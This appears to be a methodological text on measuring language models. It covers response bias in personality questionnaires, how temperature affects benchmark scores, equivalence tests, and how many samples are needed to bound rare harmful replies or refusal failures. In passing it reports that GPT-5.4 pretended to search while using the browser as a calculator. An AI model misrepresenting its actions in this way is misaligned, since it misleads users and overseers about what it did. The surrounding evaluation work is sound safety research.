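Reversing the order of the options misses some *response biases*, which are tendencies to pick a position, label or end of a scale regardless of the question. A model that tends to agree with statements will agree wherever "agree" appears in the list. To detect this, psychologists use *reverse-keyed* items, which are statements that a person high in the trait being measured should disagree with. In a test of neuroticism, for example, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed.

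Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, applied this idea to 56 chat models. They describe a respondent's answer x to an item as

x = m + k(θ - m) + b + ε

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's trait, b is its response bias and ε is noise. The key k is +1 for forward-keyed items and -1 for reverse-keyed ones. The trait therefore moves answers to the two kinds of items in opposite directions, while the bias moves them in the same direction.

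The table shows three invented models on a scale from 1 to 5, whose midpoint is 3, with no noise.

| Trait θ | Bias b | "I worry about things" | "I keep my cool" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 3.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

A test with only the first statement would give all three models a score of 4, however often the evaluator repeated it. With both answers, she can calculate the trait as the midpoint plus half the difference between the answers, and the bias as half their sum minus the midpoint. For the last model, the trait is 3 + (4 - 4)/2 = 3 and the bias is (4 + 4)/2 - 3 = 1, so its apparent worry came entirely from a tendency to choose high numbers.

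Meyer and colleagues gave the models a 300-item personality questionnaire with a nearly even mix of both kinds of items, and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people who had taken the same test. They generated the answers at temperature 0 and started a new conversation for each item. Five of the models gave the same number for all 300 items. These models would have scored as perfectly stable on every trait in a test of sampling stability.

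To find out why respondents differed, Meyer and colleagues correlated each respondent's average answer to forward-keyed items with its average answer to reverse-keyed ones. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those who agree more with "I worry about things" will agree less with "I keep my cool," and the correlation ρ will be negative. If they differ mainly in bias, ρ will be positive. Under the model above, bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the variation.

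For neuroticism, the correlation was -0.82 among people and +0.68 among the models, so bias accounted for 9% of the variation in people and 84% in the models. Across the five personality traits, the shares were 9 to 16% for people and 81 to 90% for models. Without the five models that always gave the same number, the models' shares are still about 78 to 87%.

These percentages describe differences between models, so they don't show how much of any one model's answers comes from bias. If training had made all 56 models equally calm, bias would account for nearly all the variation between them, even though each model had a real tendency toward calm. But the models' estimated trait scores cluster near the midpoint of each scale rather than near the calm or agreeable end, which doesn't fit this explanation well.

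The same bias can make a questionnaire look reliable. Psychologists often judge a scale by Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers to its items are related. Values close to 1 indicate high consistency. Meyer and colleagues calculated alpha for 29 scales and tasks covering personality and risk-taking. On scales with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96, which researchers would normally take as evidence of a coherent trait. On balanced scales, the models' consistency fell to about zero, while people's fell much less.

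Behavioral tasks had the same weakness. If the riskier of two lotteries is always option B, a model that tends to choose the label "B" will look like a risk-taker. The test has to include pairs in which the riskier lottery is option A.

The bias was weaker in more capable models but did not disappear. The ten commercial models, which included versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, had about as much bias as the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as much on openness and extraversion. Ten models are too few for firm conclusions about commercial systems.

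Sampling at a higher temperature would probably not change the overall result. When Meyer and colleagues also read the open-weight models' token probabilities directly, a scale's consistency still depended on its share of reverse-keyed items. Reversing the response scale for every item did not remove this pattern. They suggest reversing it for only half the items, which might separate bias from trait without new statements, but they have not tested this.

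Their study leaves open whether the models lack stable traits or whether questionnaires written for people fail to measure them. An item such as "I like to go to parties" may not mean much when a language model answers it. The response bias was stable, with much the same direction and size within one type of questionnaire. It is a real tendency of the model, and repeated sampling would confirm it. But a tendency to choose high numbers predicts little about how the model will act when it isn't answering on a rating scale.

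### Dividing the 80 runs among four prompts

The evaluator of the car ban can test for both kinds of bias without extra runs. She can replace the 80 runs of one prompt with 20 runs each of four prompts, one for each combination of two opposite statements and two orders of the options. The table shows the answer each explanation predicts.

| Should the city ... | Order of options | Favors a ban | Tends to say "yes" | Picks the first option |
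|---|---|---|---|---|
| ban private cars from its center? | Yes, no | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ban private cars from its center? | No, yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| keep its center open to private cars? | Yes, no | No | Yes | Yes |
| keep its center open to private cars? | No, yes | No | Yes | No |

If her original prompt listed "yes" first, it was the prompt in the top row, where all three explanations predict the same answer, so running it more times could not have shown which explanation was right.

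She should look at the four results separately before averaging them. Brucks and Toubia found that averaging over all 32 versions of their prompts eliminated the biases from order and labels. But averaging Park and colleagues' two political results would give about half conservative and half liberal, which would make the model look undecided even though it followed the order of the list almost every time.

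Dividing the runs can also improve a measurement. Didenko and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which GPT-4 compared pairs of answers. With repeated samples in a single order, its verdicts agreed with human judgments 60.9% of the time. Using both orders at the same total cost raised agreement to 62.5% for GPT-4, and from 55.6% to 58.7% for ChatGPT.

Even a clean result can be ambiguous. A model might answer "no" to both statements because it tends to disagree, or because it favors something in between, such as a ban on weekdays. The evaluator could distinguish these explanations by adding "unsure" or a partial ban to the options, or by letting the model answer in its own words.

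## When a benchmark score stays flat across temperatures, what has been shown?

The evaluator's question about car bans is a single prompt, but most published evidence on temperature comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an overall score, usually the share of correct answers. Researchers often call a result robust if the score hardly moves between temperatures, even though many answers can change while the score stays steady, and a small test can miss a real change in the score itself.

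### Short answers and long ones

Renze and Guven (2024), in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, tested nine models on multiple-choice questions in subjects such as science, law and medicine. The models answered every question ten times at each temperature. Average accuracy did not change significantly between T = 0 and T = 1.

GPT-3.5 was tested much more thoroughly than the other eight models. It was given a 1,000-question exam, and also a 100-question exam with five prompting methods and temperatures up to 1.6. The other models were given only the 100-question exam, with one prompt and temperatures up to 1. GPT-3.5's accuracy dropped quickly above T = 1 and reached zero at about 1.6, where its text was incoherent.

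Renze and Guven also used a statistical test that was weak for this purpose. The Kruskal-Wallis test checks for differences between independent groups. If temperature had no effect and each of the eleven temperatures had its own random set of questions, the test statistic, H, would average 10. For seven of the nine models, H was between 1.7 and 3.8, which would be rare for independent groups and happened here because every temperature used the same 100 questions.

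The test therefore compared the effect of temperature with the large differences between easy and hard questions, which could easily hide a small but consistent decline. Most of the models did score slightly lower as the temperature rose. Comparing scores on the same question at different temperatures would have better tested whether that decline was real.

*The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared greedy decoding with untruncated sampling at T = 1 on benchmarks ranging from multiple-choice questions to programming. The table covers four of the benchmarks and two of the models.

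| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-4-Turbo, greedy | GPT-4-Turbo, T = 1 | Qwen2-7B, greedy | Qwen2-7B, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixEval (short answers) | 4,000 | 89.2 | 88.8 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| MMLU-Redux (multiple choice) | 3,000 | 82.6 | 82.4 | 64.4 | 61.7 |
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 1,319 | 84.5 | 83.8 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 89.6 | 84.1 | 67.7 | 48.2 |

MixEval and MMLU-Redux were the most consistent benchmarks, which Song and colleagues attribute to the narrow range of possible answers. This fits the losses in the table, since a program allows many more errors than a short answer. But a multiple-choice format doesn't guarantee stability, as the MMLU-STEM losses in an earlier section show.

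The benchmarks also differed in how much their scores varied between runs at T = 1. Qwen2-7B's best and worst runs were 27.4 points apart on HumanEval and 0.6 points apart on MixEval. Part of this difference arises because HumanEval has far fewer questions, so each one affects the score more. Song and colleagues also ran HumanEval 128 times but MixEval only 16 times, which gave HumanEval more chances for an extreme score.

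A single greedy run can be misleading, as one GSM8K problem shows. A boy's parents pay $60 for ten karate classes and won't sign him up again if the cost exceeds $10 per class attended. The question is how many classes he can miss. Qwen2-7B gave the right answer, 4, with greedy decoding, but it was wrong in 89% of 128 samples at T = 1. The greedy answer was right only by luck, because the model subtracted the $6 price per class from the $10 limit when it should have divided $60 by $10 to find that he must attend six.

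### Reasoning models on small tests

Developers often test reasoning models on small sets of contest problems. AIME, an American mathematics competition, has only 30 problems a year, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points.

Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, ran several reasoning models 64 times each on the 2024 AIME problems. For DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small open-weight model, the best and worst runs differed by more than 20 points. Models with up to 32 billion parameters were unstable too.

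Mu and colleagues trace the swings to *uncertain problems*, which they define as those a model solves in at least 20% but less than 80% of runs. A short calculation supports them. If p_i is the chance of solving problem i and the answers are independent, the standard deviation of the score across runs is

standard deviation = sqrt(sum_i p_i(1 - p_i)) / n

where n is the number of problems. A problem that the model always or never solves adds nothing to the sum, while one it solves half the time adds the most.

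Suppose a model solves 10 of the 30 problems half the time and its results on the other 20 never change. The standard deviation of its score is then sqrt(10 × 0.25)/30, or 5.3 points, and the best and worst of 64 runs should differ by about 24 points even if nothing about the model changes. With the same mix of problems in a test of 1,200, the standard deviation would be only 0.8 points.

*Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-focused models, gives figures for a wider range of tests. The developers ran every benchmark three times, changing only the seed. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than 1 point, but on a benchmark of 100 questions the standard deviation reached 4.2 points.

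In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine small reasoning models with 20 seeds each and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. If the answers to 30 problems are independent, the score's standard deviation can't exceed 9.1 points. The higher figures may therefore describe the gap between the best and worst runs, or another source of variation may have added to the sampling noise.

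The study also varied the temperature from 0 to 1, averaging over seeds at each temperature, and accuracy changed by up to 15%. Higher temperatures tended to give higher but less consistent scores. Several published improvements to one of these models were no larger than the variation in its score between seeds.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on such small tests. In the example with ten uncertain problems, averaging ten runs would reduce the standard deviation from 5.3 to 1.7 points. Five runs may be too few. Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) used 50 runs per model on the 2025 AIME problems and warns that two separate sets of five runs can lead to different conclusions.

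Fixing the seed or using greedy decoding makes the score repeatable but not more representative. In *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025), scores fluctuated less when researchers reused one seed, but varied across 16 seeds by much more than the normal fluctuation. Mu and colleagues found that greedy decoding made uncertain problems look certain, because the model gave nearly the same answer every time. The greedy result on one AIME problem flipped after one more training step.

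### What developers now recommend

Renze and Guven recommended T = 0 for problem-solving because it made results repeatable with no apparent loss of accuracy. Developers of reasoning models now advise against that setting. Qwen's *Quickstart*, the guide to Alibaba's Qwen3 models, recommends a temperature of 0.6 when the model reasons before answering. It tells users not to use greedy decoding, which can lead to worse performance and "endless repetitions." Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* recommends keeping the default of 1.0 and warns of similar problems at lower values.

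*Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) measured these repetitions in a version of Qwen3-32B whose weights had been compressed to 2 bits each. With greedy decoding, 28.8% of its outputs looped and its accuracy was 60.6%. At T = 0.6, 18.0% looped and accuracy rose to 65.0%. Such heavy compression damages a model, so the effect may be smaller in the uncompressed version. The compressed Qwen3-8B scored 16 to 17% at both temperatures, but only because nearly all its outputs looped or reached the length limit, so its flat score was a sign of failure rather than robustness.

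Raising the temperature can even improve one model's score and lower another's. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) tested six models on mechanical engineering tasks. The success rate of Ministral-3, which answered without extended reasoning, fell from 54% at T = 0 to 42% at T = 1. When OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b reasoned at length, it improved as the temperature rose. An average over such models could look flat even though temperature affected all of them.

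The developer's advice doesn't always settle which values to use. FriendliAI's *Qwen3.6 Highlights*, a hosting company's copy of the model's documentation, recommends T = 1.0 for general tasks with reasoning, up from 0.6 for Qwen3. In *Inconsistent parameters recommendation*, the user PhilippeEiffel pointed out that a Qwen3.6 model's documentation gives two conflicting recommendations for reasoning tasks with the thinking mode off. One sets top-p to 0.95 and top-k to 20, and the other sets them to 1.0 and 40.

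Some Google models no longer let users set the temperature. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* page, the model ignores custom values for temperature, top-k and top-p. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* tells developers to remove these deprecated parameters from their code.

### The same score from different answers

Suppose a model answers 100 questions once at T = 0 and once at T = 1, with these results.

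| | Right at T = 1 | Wrong at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right at T = 0 | 60 | 10 |
| Wrong at T = 0 | 10 | 20 |

The score is 70% both times, although the model switched between right and wrong on a fifth of the questions. The model may also have given two different wrong answers to some of the 20 questions it got wrong twice.

Renze and Guven found this pattern in GPT-3.5. Its results differed significantly between temperatures on two of the large exam's ten question sets, analytical reasoning from law school admission tests and SAT mathematics. At T = 0, the model got a question either right on every attempt or wrong on every attempt, while at higher temperatures its results were more mixed. Renze and Guven report that accuracy on individual problems varied significantly but the average stayed about the same.

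*The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) reports that overall accuracy also hides changed predictions when the prompt contains irrelevant text. Whether a model looks stable can also depend on the measure used. In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026), a study of language models as simulated survey respondents, one measure moved by at most 0.033 within each model between T = 0.1 and T = 1.5, while another rose with temperature.

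Changed answers aren't necessarily an effect of temperature, because two runs at the same temperature also differ. If a model has a 50% chance of getting a question right, its score on that question will differ between two runs at T = 1 about half the time. The evaluator should run the test twice at T = 1 and count how many answers change. If 20 answers change there too, the 20 changes between T = 0 and T = 1 don't indicate an unusual effect.

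*One Bias Score, Two Factors* used this kind of baseline to study option order. For most of the closed models it tested, asking the same question again changed the answer about as often as reordering the options did. Only GPT-6 Luna changed its answers clearly more often when the options were reordered. Without the repeated runs, ordinary variation between runs would have looked like an effect of order.

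Few switches on an easy test may only reflect a ceiling effect, since a model that scores 95% at both temperatures can have switched between right and wrong on at most 10% of the questions.

### Why "no significant difference" is not equality

An ordinary significance test checks whether the data contradict the assumption that two settings perform equally well. With a small sample, the data may not contradict it even when the difference is large.

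Suppose a model scores 70% at each of two temperatures, with a separate set of 100 questions for each. The standard error of the difference is sqrt(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or 6.5 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 13 points either way. The identical scores are therefore compatible with a true drop from 70% to 57%.

The same uncertainty applies to small differences that researchers interpret as real. *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) collected 156 answers at each of four temperatures. The model got 49 right at T = 0, 50 at both T = 0.4 and T = 0.7, and 46 at T = 1. The paper presents this as a sign that some randomness can help with mathematics, but the improvement over T = 0 is one correct answer. If the answers were independent, the 95% interval for a difference between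 two temperatures would be about plus or minus 10 percentage points.

Grover's finding that a base model lost accuracy at higher temperatures also rests on a small difference, about five fewer correct answers on a test of 240 problems.

Using the same questions at both temperatures makes the comparison more precise, because a question that is hard at one setting is usually hard at the other. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which compares compressed models with their originals, explains that the precision of such a paired comparison depends on how often the two sets of results disagree, not on how hard the questions are. If the average scores are equal and a share d of n questions switches between right and wrong, the standard error is sqrt(d/n). The 95% interval is therefore 8.8 points either way in the example with 20 switches, and would be 3.9 points with only 4.

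### Testing for equivalence

Unlike an ordinary test, an *equivalence test* starts from the assumption that the difference is large enough to matter, and the evaluator has to show otherwise. It usually consists of two one-sided tests, one to rule out a large increase and one to rule out a large decrease. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses an equivalence test because an ordinary test without a significant result "cannot establish equivalence."

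Before looking at the results, the evaluator chooses a margin, the smallest difference in scores she would care about. She then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference in scores between the two settings. If the whole interval lies between minus the margin and plus the margin, she can call the scores equivalent. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the method uses two one-sided tests, one for each end of that range, each with a 5% risk of error.

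With 20 switches in 100 questions, the 90% interval extends 7.4 points either way, so she could claim equivalence within 10 points but not within 5. With 4 switches, the interval extends 3.3 points either way, and she could claim equivalence within 5 points.

A good margin depends on the purpose of the comparison. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a margin of 5 points because its main groups of models differed by 30 to 48 points. The translation study used 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, about a fifth of the scores' standard deviation. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) used 5 points, which was also its threshold for an effect worth noticing. The paper acknowledges that its equivalence result is therefore compatible with an effect of that size.

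Two scores can differ significantly on an ordinary test and still count as equivalent on an equivalence test. *NOLLI* (2026) compared twelve models on English and Korean versions of puzzles. Four of them had significantly different scores in the two languages, but the gaps were at most 4.8 points, well within the chosen margin of 10. That margin suits a benchmark with broad bands of difficulty, but it would be too wide for a leaderboard on which neighboring models are 2 points apart.

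Demonstrating equivalence within a narrow margin requires many questions. The table shows roughly how many an evaluator needs for an 80% chance of success when there is no true difference.

| Comparison | Margin of 5 points | Margin of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Separate questions for each setting, 70% accuracy | 1,440 per setting | 8,990 per setting |
| Same questions, 20% switch between right and wrong | 690 | 4,280 |
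| Same questions, 4% switch between right and wrong | 140 | 860 |

If the scores really differ by 1 point and the margin is 2, showing equivalence takes nearly three times as many questions as it would if the scores were truly equal. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* tested for equivalence within 2 points on its set of 1,037 questions, but not on the official 77-question test, which was too small for that margin.

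A paired comparison requires the evaluator to record which question each result belongs to. *The Deterministic Horizon* covered 5,000 problems, but its saved results could not be matched across conditions, so the equivalence test had to use the averages of three runs. Matching the individual results would have required no further model calls.

In a sweep over eleven temperatures, the evaluator can choose one as the reference, such as the developer's recommended setting, and compare the other ten with it question by question. If she claims equivalence only when all ten comparisons pass, the number of comparisons doesn't increase her risk of a false claim. If she has several runs per question, she should compare each question's average accuracy rather than pick one run.

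### Rankings and published effects

Researchers often use a temperature sweep to check a narrower claim, such as that one model scores higher than another or that a new method improves accuracy. A flat curve is good evidence that such a result isn't due to one decoding choice. Some answers may change with temperature without affecting the conclusion, as long as the changes don't favor one model or method over the other.

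In the values benchmark by Didenko and colleagues, changing the temperature affected the ranking of models less than any other factor they tested. Agreement between the rankings was 0.962, where 1 means they are identical. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, the ranking of the four models was the same at T = 0 and T = 1.

In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of check on a method for improving accuracy. The method finds a word in the prompt that strongly influences the response but that the model judges irrelevant, then suppresses that word's direct influence. With greedy decoding, it raised Qwen-3.5-4B's accuracy on GSM8K from 72.3% to 81.2%. The final answer changed on 23.0% of the questions where they intervened, so the net gain of 8.9 points understates how much changed.

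They then repeated the comparison five times at T = 1 on 300 of the questions. Accuracy rose from 74.1% to 79.6%, a smaller gain than with greedy decoding but still clear, with standard deviations between runs of 1.0 and 2.3 points. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the same model's gain fell from 2.1 points with greedy decoding to 0.5 at T = 1, less than the variation between runs. The repeated runs therefore support the large improvement in mathematics much more than the small one in general knowledge.

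Close rankings can also reverse when the decoding settings change. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult technical requests, Song and colleagues found that Qwen2-7B beat Llama-3-8B by 23.7 to 23.5 with greedy decoding, but Llama-3-8B led by 18.4 to 16.1 at T = 1.

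## How many identical samples does it take to rule out a rare or borderline response?

A benchmark score averages over many questions, but sometimes a single kind of response matters. If a model refuses a dangerous request in all 20 runs, an evaluator will want to know how often it might still comply.

Suppose the model departs from its usual response with probability p on every run. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no exception in n runs is (1 - p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

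p = 1 - 0.05^(1/n), or approximately 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to -3, and ln(1 - p) is close to -p when p is small. If the true rate were above the bound, a set of samples this size would include at least one exception more than 95% of the time.

| Runs | Upper bound if all runs match | Chance of seeing a 1% response | Chance of seeing a 1-in-100,000 response |
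|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 18% | 0.02% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 63% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | over 99.9% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | over 99.9% | 9.5% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | over 99.9% | 95% |

After twenty matching runs, a different response could therefore still occur as often as about one time in seven. Matching runs are much stronger evidence against a borderline case, because a model evenly split between two answers would give the same one six times in a row only 3% of the time. Ruling out a minority answer with a probability of 20% takes 14 matching runs, and ruling out one with a probability of 5% takes 59.

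The evaluator who asked about car bans has 80 matching answers, 20 at each of four temperatures. If she treats them as one sample, the upper bound on the average rate of other answers across the four temperatures is 3.7%. At her highest temperature, where other answers are usually most common, she has only 20 answers, so the bound is 13.9%.

She can still learn a lot about lower temperatures from high-temperature runs if the model answers with one token, has only one rival answer and samples without truncation. Under the two-answer formula, the rival's odds at T = 1 are the square of its odds at T = 2. If a thousand runs at T = 2 all match, the rival's probability is at most about 0.3% at that temperature, and so at most about nine in a million at T = 1. Reaching that bound by sampling at T = 1 would take more than 300,000 matching runs. This method fails for longer replies, where temperature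 can change which final answer is most common.

These bounds apply only to one prompt at particular settings, and they require independent runs. Greedy runs are not independent, so a thousand of them with different seeds amount to one observation, apart from rounding noise.

Reusing seeds causes a similar problem. If 20 runs at one temperature share five seeds and the system applies them exactly, the evaluator has only five distinct observations, and her bound is 45%. Runs with the same seed at two nearby temperatures may also resemble each other more than independent runs, because they start from the same random draws.

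### Refusals in 20 configurations

Many safety tests run each harmful request once. In the October 2026 revision of *The Instability of Safety*, Erik Larsen measured how often another run would give a different result. He tested four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests from two public test sets, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labeled each of the 70,080 replies as a refusal, partial help or compliance.

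Most requests got the same label in all 20 configurations. At least one label differed on 18% of requests for Gemma 3 12B and on 26 to 28% for the other three models. Many of these requests still had a clear majority label. Only 7 to 12% of requests had fewer than 16 matching labels out of 20.

The next table shows how often the label changed among the five seeds at a single temperature.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Average |
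|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 7.8% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% | 13.9% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% | 16.8% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% | 19.4% |

These rates depend on the number of seeds. If a model gives a request its less common label 10% of the time, five runs will reveal a change in only 41% of tests, while 20 runs will reveal one in 88%. More seeds would therefore have exposed more borderline requests. The requests with no changes are also less certain than they look, because five matching labels at T = 1 are, on their own, compatible with a different label in up to 45% of runs.

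Most of the unstable requests were debatably harmful. Of the 112 requests involving copyrighted material, 89% had fewer than 16 matching labels, compared with 22% of the hacking requests and none of the 15 self-harm requests. Larsen suggests that safety training gives clear guidance on self-harm but not on whether reproducing copyrighted text counts as harm.

The exact shares are doubtful. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword afterward, and his figures work out to about 132 unstable requests on copyright, hacking and misinformation alone, but he reports at most 125 in total for any single model. Overlapping categories might explain this. The general pattern is more reliable than the percentages, because a separate analysis also found that the most unstable requests mainly concerned copyright.

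### How much of the instability is real?

Temperature had a statistically significant but small average effect on stability. Kendall's W, which measures how consistent the stability ranking of the four temperatures is across requests, was 0.038 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (the same ranking on every request). With 3,504 combinations of model and request, even a pattern this weak can be statistically significant.

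On average, 97.7% of labels matched the most common one at T = 0, compared with 94.2% at T = 1. We should expect a small average effect like this if most refusals are nearly certain and temperature mainly changes the few borderline ones.

Some changes came from the judge rather than the tested model. Larsen had two judges label the replies of two models, and the judges agreed on 89.1% of them. But most of the replies were refusals, so judges who assigned labels at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 71% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.62. In the most common disagreement, which covered 1,580 replies, the Llama judge labeled the reply a refusal and the Claude judge labeled it partial help. More seriously, the Llama judge labeled as refusals 940 of the 2,915 replies that the Claude judge labeled as compliance.

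When Larsen kept only the replies on which both judges agreed, the share of requests with a changed label fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. This filter can discard borderline replies along with errors, so the drop doesn't measure judge error alone.

Identical replies provide a cleaner test, because any difference in their labels must come from the judge. Qwen 2.5's five greedy replies matched character for character on 154 requests, yet the judge gave mixed labels on nine of them. Those nine are among the model's 81 label changes at T = 0. Llama's greedy replies matched on 643 requests, and the judge gave mixed labels on only one.

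The three-way labels also make the instability look more serious than it may be. On average, 24.9% of requests changed label across the 20 configurations. If partial help counts as refusal, the figure falls to 11.4%, so more than half of the requests that changed label switched only between partial help and refusal.

Both percentages pool runs at four temperatures, although a user normally gets replies at only one. They also count changes across 20 runs, so we can't compare them directly with the five-run rates at each temperature.

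Larsen's estimate of how many runs an evaluator needs has a different weakness, which is that the runs being tested also help determine the answer they are tested against. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single run matched the majority label of all 20 runs 92.5% of the time, and the majority of three runs matched it 95.1% of the time. Because Larsen treats the 20-run majority as the correct answer, using all 20 runs gives 100% agreement by construction.

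Suppose a model refuses a request half the time and complies half the time. One run will match a new run 50% of the time. But a run will match the majority of five runs that include it 69% of the time on average, because it counts toward that majority. The evaluator could avoid this bias by comparing each run with a separate set of runs.

Larsen's advice that one run is enough at T = 0 has the same problem. A single run at that setting matched the five-run majority 98.7% of the time. One greedy run therefore predicts other greedy runs well, but it doesn't show how often the model would comply at the temperature users get.

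### What changes at deployment scale

Larsen's borderline requests show up within a few runs. A response with a probability of one in 100,000 will almost never appear in a test of that size, but would occur about 100 times in 10 million conversations.

A test can miss such rates, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-5 models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) compared the company's tests with real ChatGPT conversations. On a set of difficult prompts about extremism, the unsafe rate was 0.0% for all four models. In actual use, the rate of disallowed extremist content rose more than fivefold, from 0.8 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 4.6 with GPT-5.4.

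Williams and colleagues propose taking past conversations, having the new model write the next reply, and counting the failures. This method correctly predicted whether the rate of disallowed content would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 cases where it changed by at least half, compared with 7 for the difficult prompts. The predicted rates could still be far off. For example, the simulation underestimated by a factor of 21 how often GPT-5.4 used the browser as a calculator while pretending to search. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments.

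Even very large samples can miss rare behavior. An audit of about 700,000 replies from GPT-5.4 could rule out new kinds of misbehavior only if they occurred at least once in about 35,000 replies. The 3/n formula would give one in 233,000. The audit's threshold is higher because it allows for up to ten new kinds of misbehavior and assumes that each must occur ten times to be noticed reliably. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

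Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that benchmarks on which models are almost perfect can obscure the difference between 99.9% and 99.999% reliability. A model that is 99.9% reliable fails a hundred times as often as one that is 99.999% reliable. By the 3/n formula, an evaluator would need about 3,000 runs without a failure to support a claim of 99.9%, and about 300,000 to support 99.999%.

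### Estimating rare responses with fewer runs

Importance sampling can estimate the probability of a rare event without waiting for it to happen naturally. The evaluator samples from an altered distribution in which the event is more common, then corrects for the alteration by weighting each sample by its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the altered one.

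Suppose a type of response has a probability of one in 100,000 under the original distribution and one in ten under the altered one. If the ratio between the two probabilities is the same for every response of that type, each occurrence gets a weight of 1/10,000. A set of 1,000 samples from the altered distribution will contain about 100 occurrences, with a total weight of about 0.01. Dividing by 1,000 gives the original probability of one in 100,000.

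Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared this approach with others on small models of at most four layers. They used greedy decoding, so all the randomness came from the input. For each of several kinds of random text, they estimated how often a target token would be the model's top choice. The target tokens had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they established with about 4.3 billion runs.

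Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of the targets. Importance sampling gave the most accurate estimates. A second approach fitted a distribution to the network's internal values and extrapolated to the rare cases. It was also more accurate than ordinary sampling.

The second approach is still interesting because it doesn't have to find an input that causes the failure. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that there may be too many possible inputs to search thoroughly, so methods that depend on finding failures can't give us confidence that none exist. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. It is practically impossible to find an input that produces a particular code, but it is easy to estimate the code's probability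 if we treat the outputs as random.

But such estimates depend on their assumptions. Wu and Hilton's best extrapolation method splits the model's internal values into two parts and treats them as independent. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that the split guarantees only that the parts are uncorrelated, so the estimate can be biased if they are still dependent.

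Wu and Hilton studied single tokens at T = 0. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) addressed the evaluator's question more directly by estimating how often a model gives a harmful reply to one fixed request. They first measured this by brute force, with 313 harmful requests and five models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful greedy reply to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 replies per request at T = 1, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful reply. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

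With 10,000 replies per request, even rare mistakes by the judge matter. If the judge wrongly flagged one reply in 10,000, it would flag at least one reply to about 63% of the requests even if the model never gave a harmful answer. The judge's false-alarm rate was probably lower than that, at least for Olmo's style of reply, because for 82% of the requests it flagged none of Olmo's 10,000 replies. Some of the rarest cases could still be the judge's errors.

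Angell and colleagues then used importance sampling, drawing replies from altered versions of each model. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to a model's weights, so outside evaluators can't apply it to most commercial models.

It can also miss responses that the altered model rarely gives. A commenter raised a similar objection to *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, which describes a related method that mixes a model with a second one and extrapolates from the mixtures. If the second model is more likely to call a user a "numbskull" but no more likely to say "buffoon," the extrapolation will miss "buffoon."

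In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, not an altered one. They periodically shift the remaining runs toward partial replies that look more likely to lead to the rare event. They judge this from the model's internal values, so their method also needs more access than an ordinary API gives.

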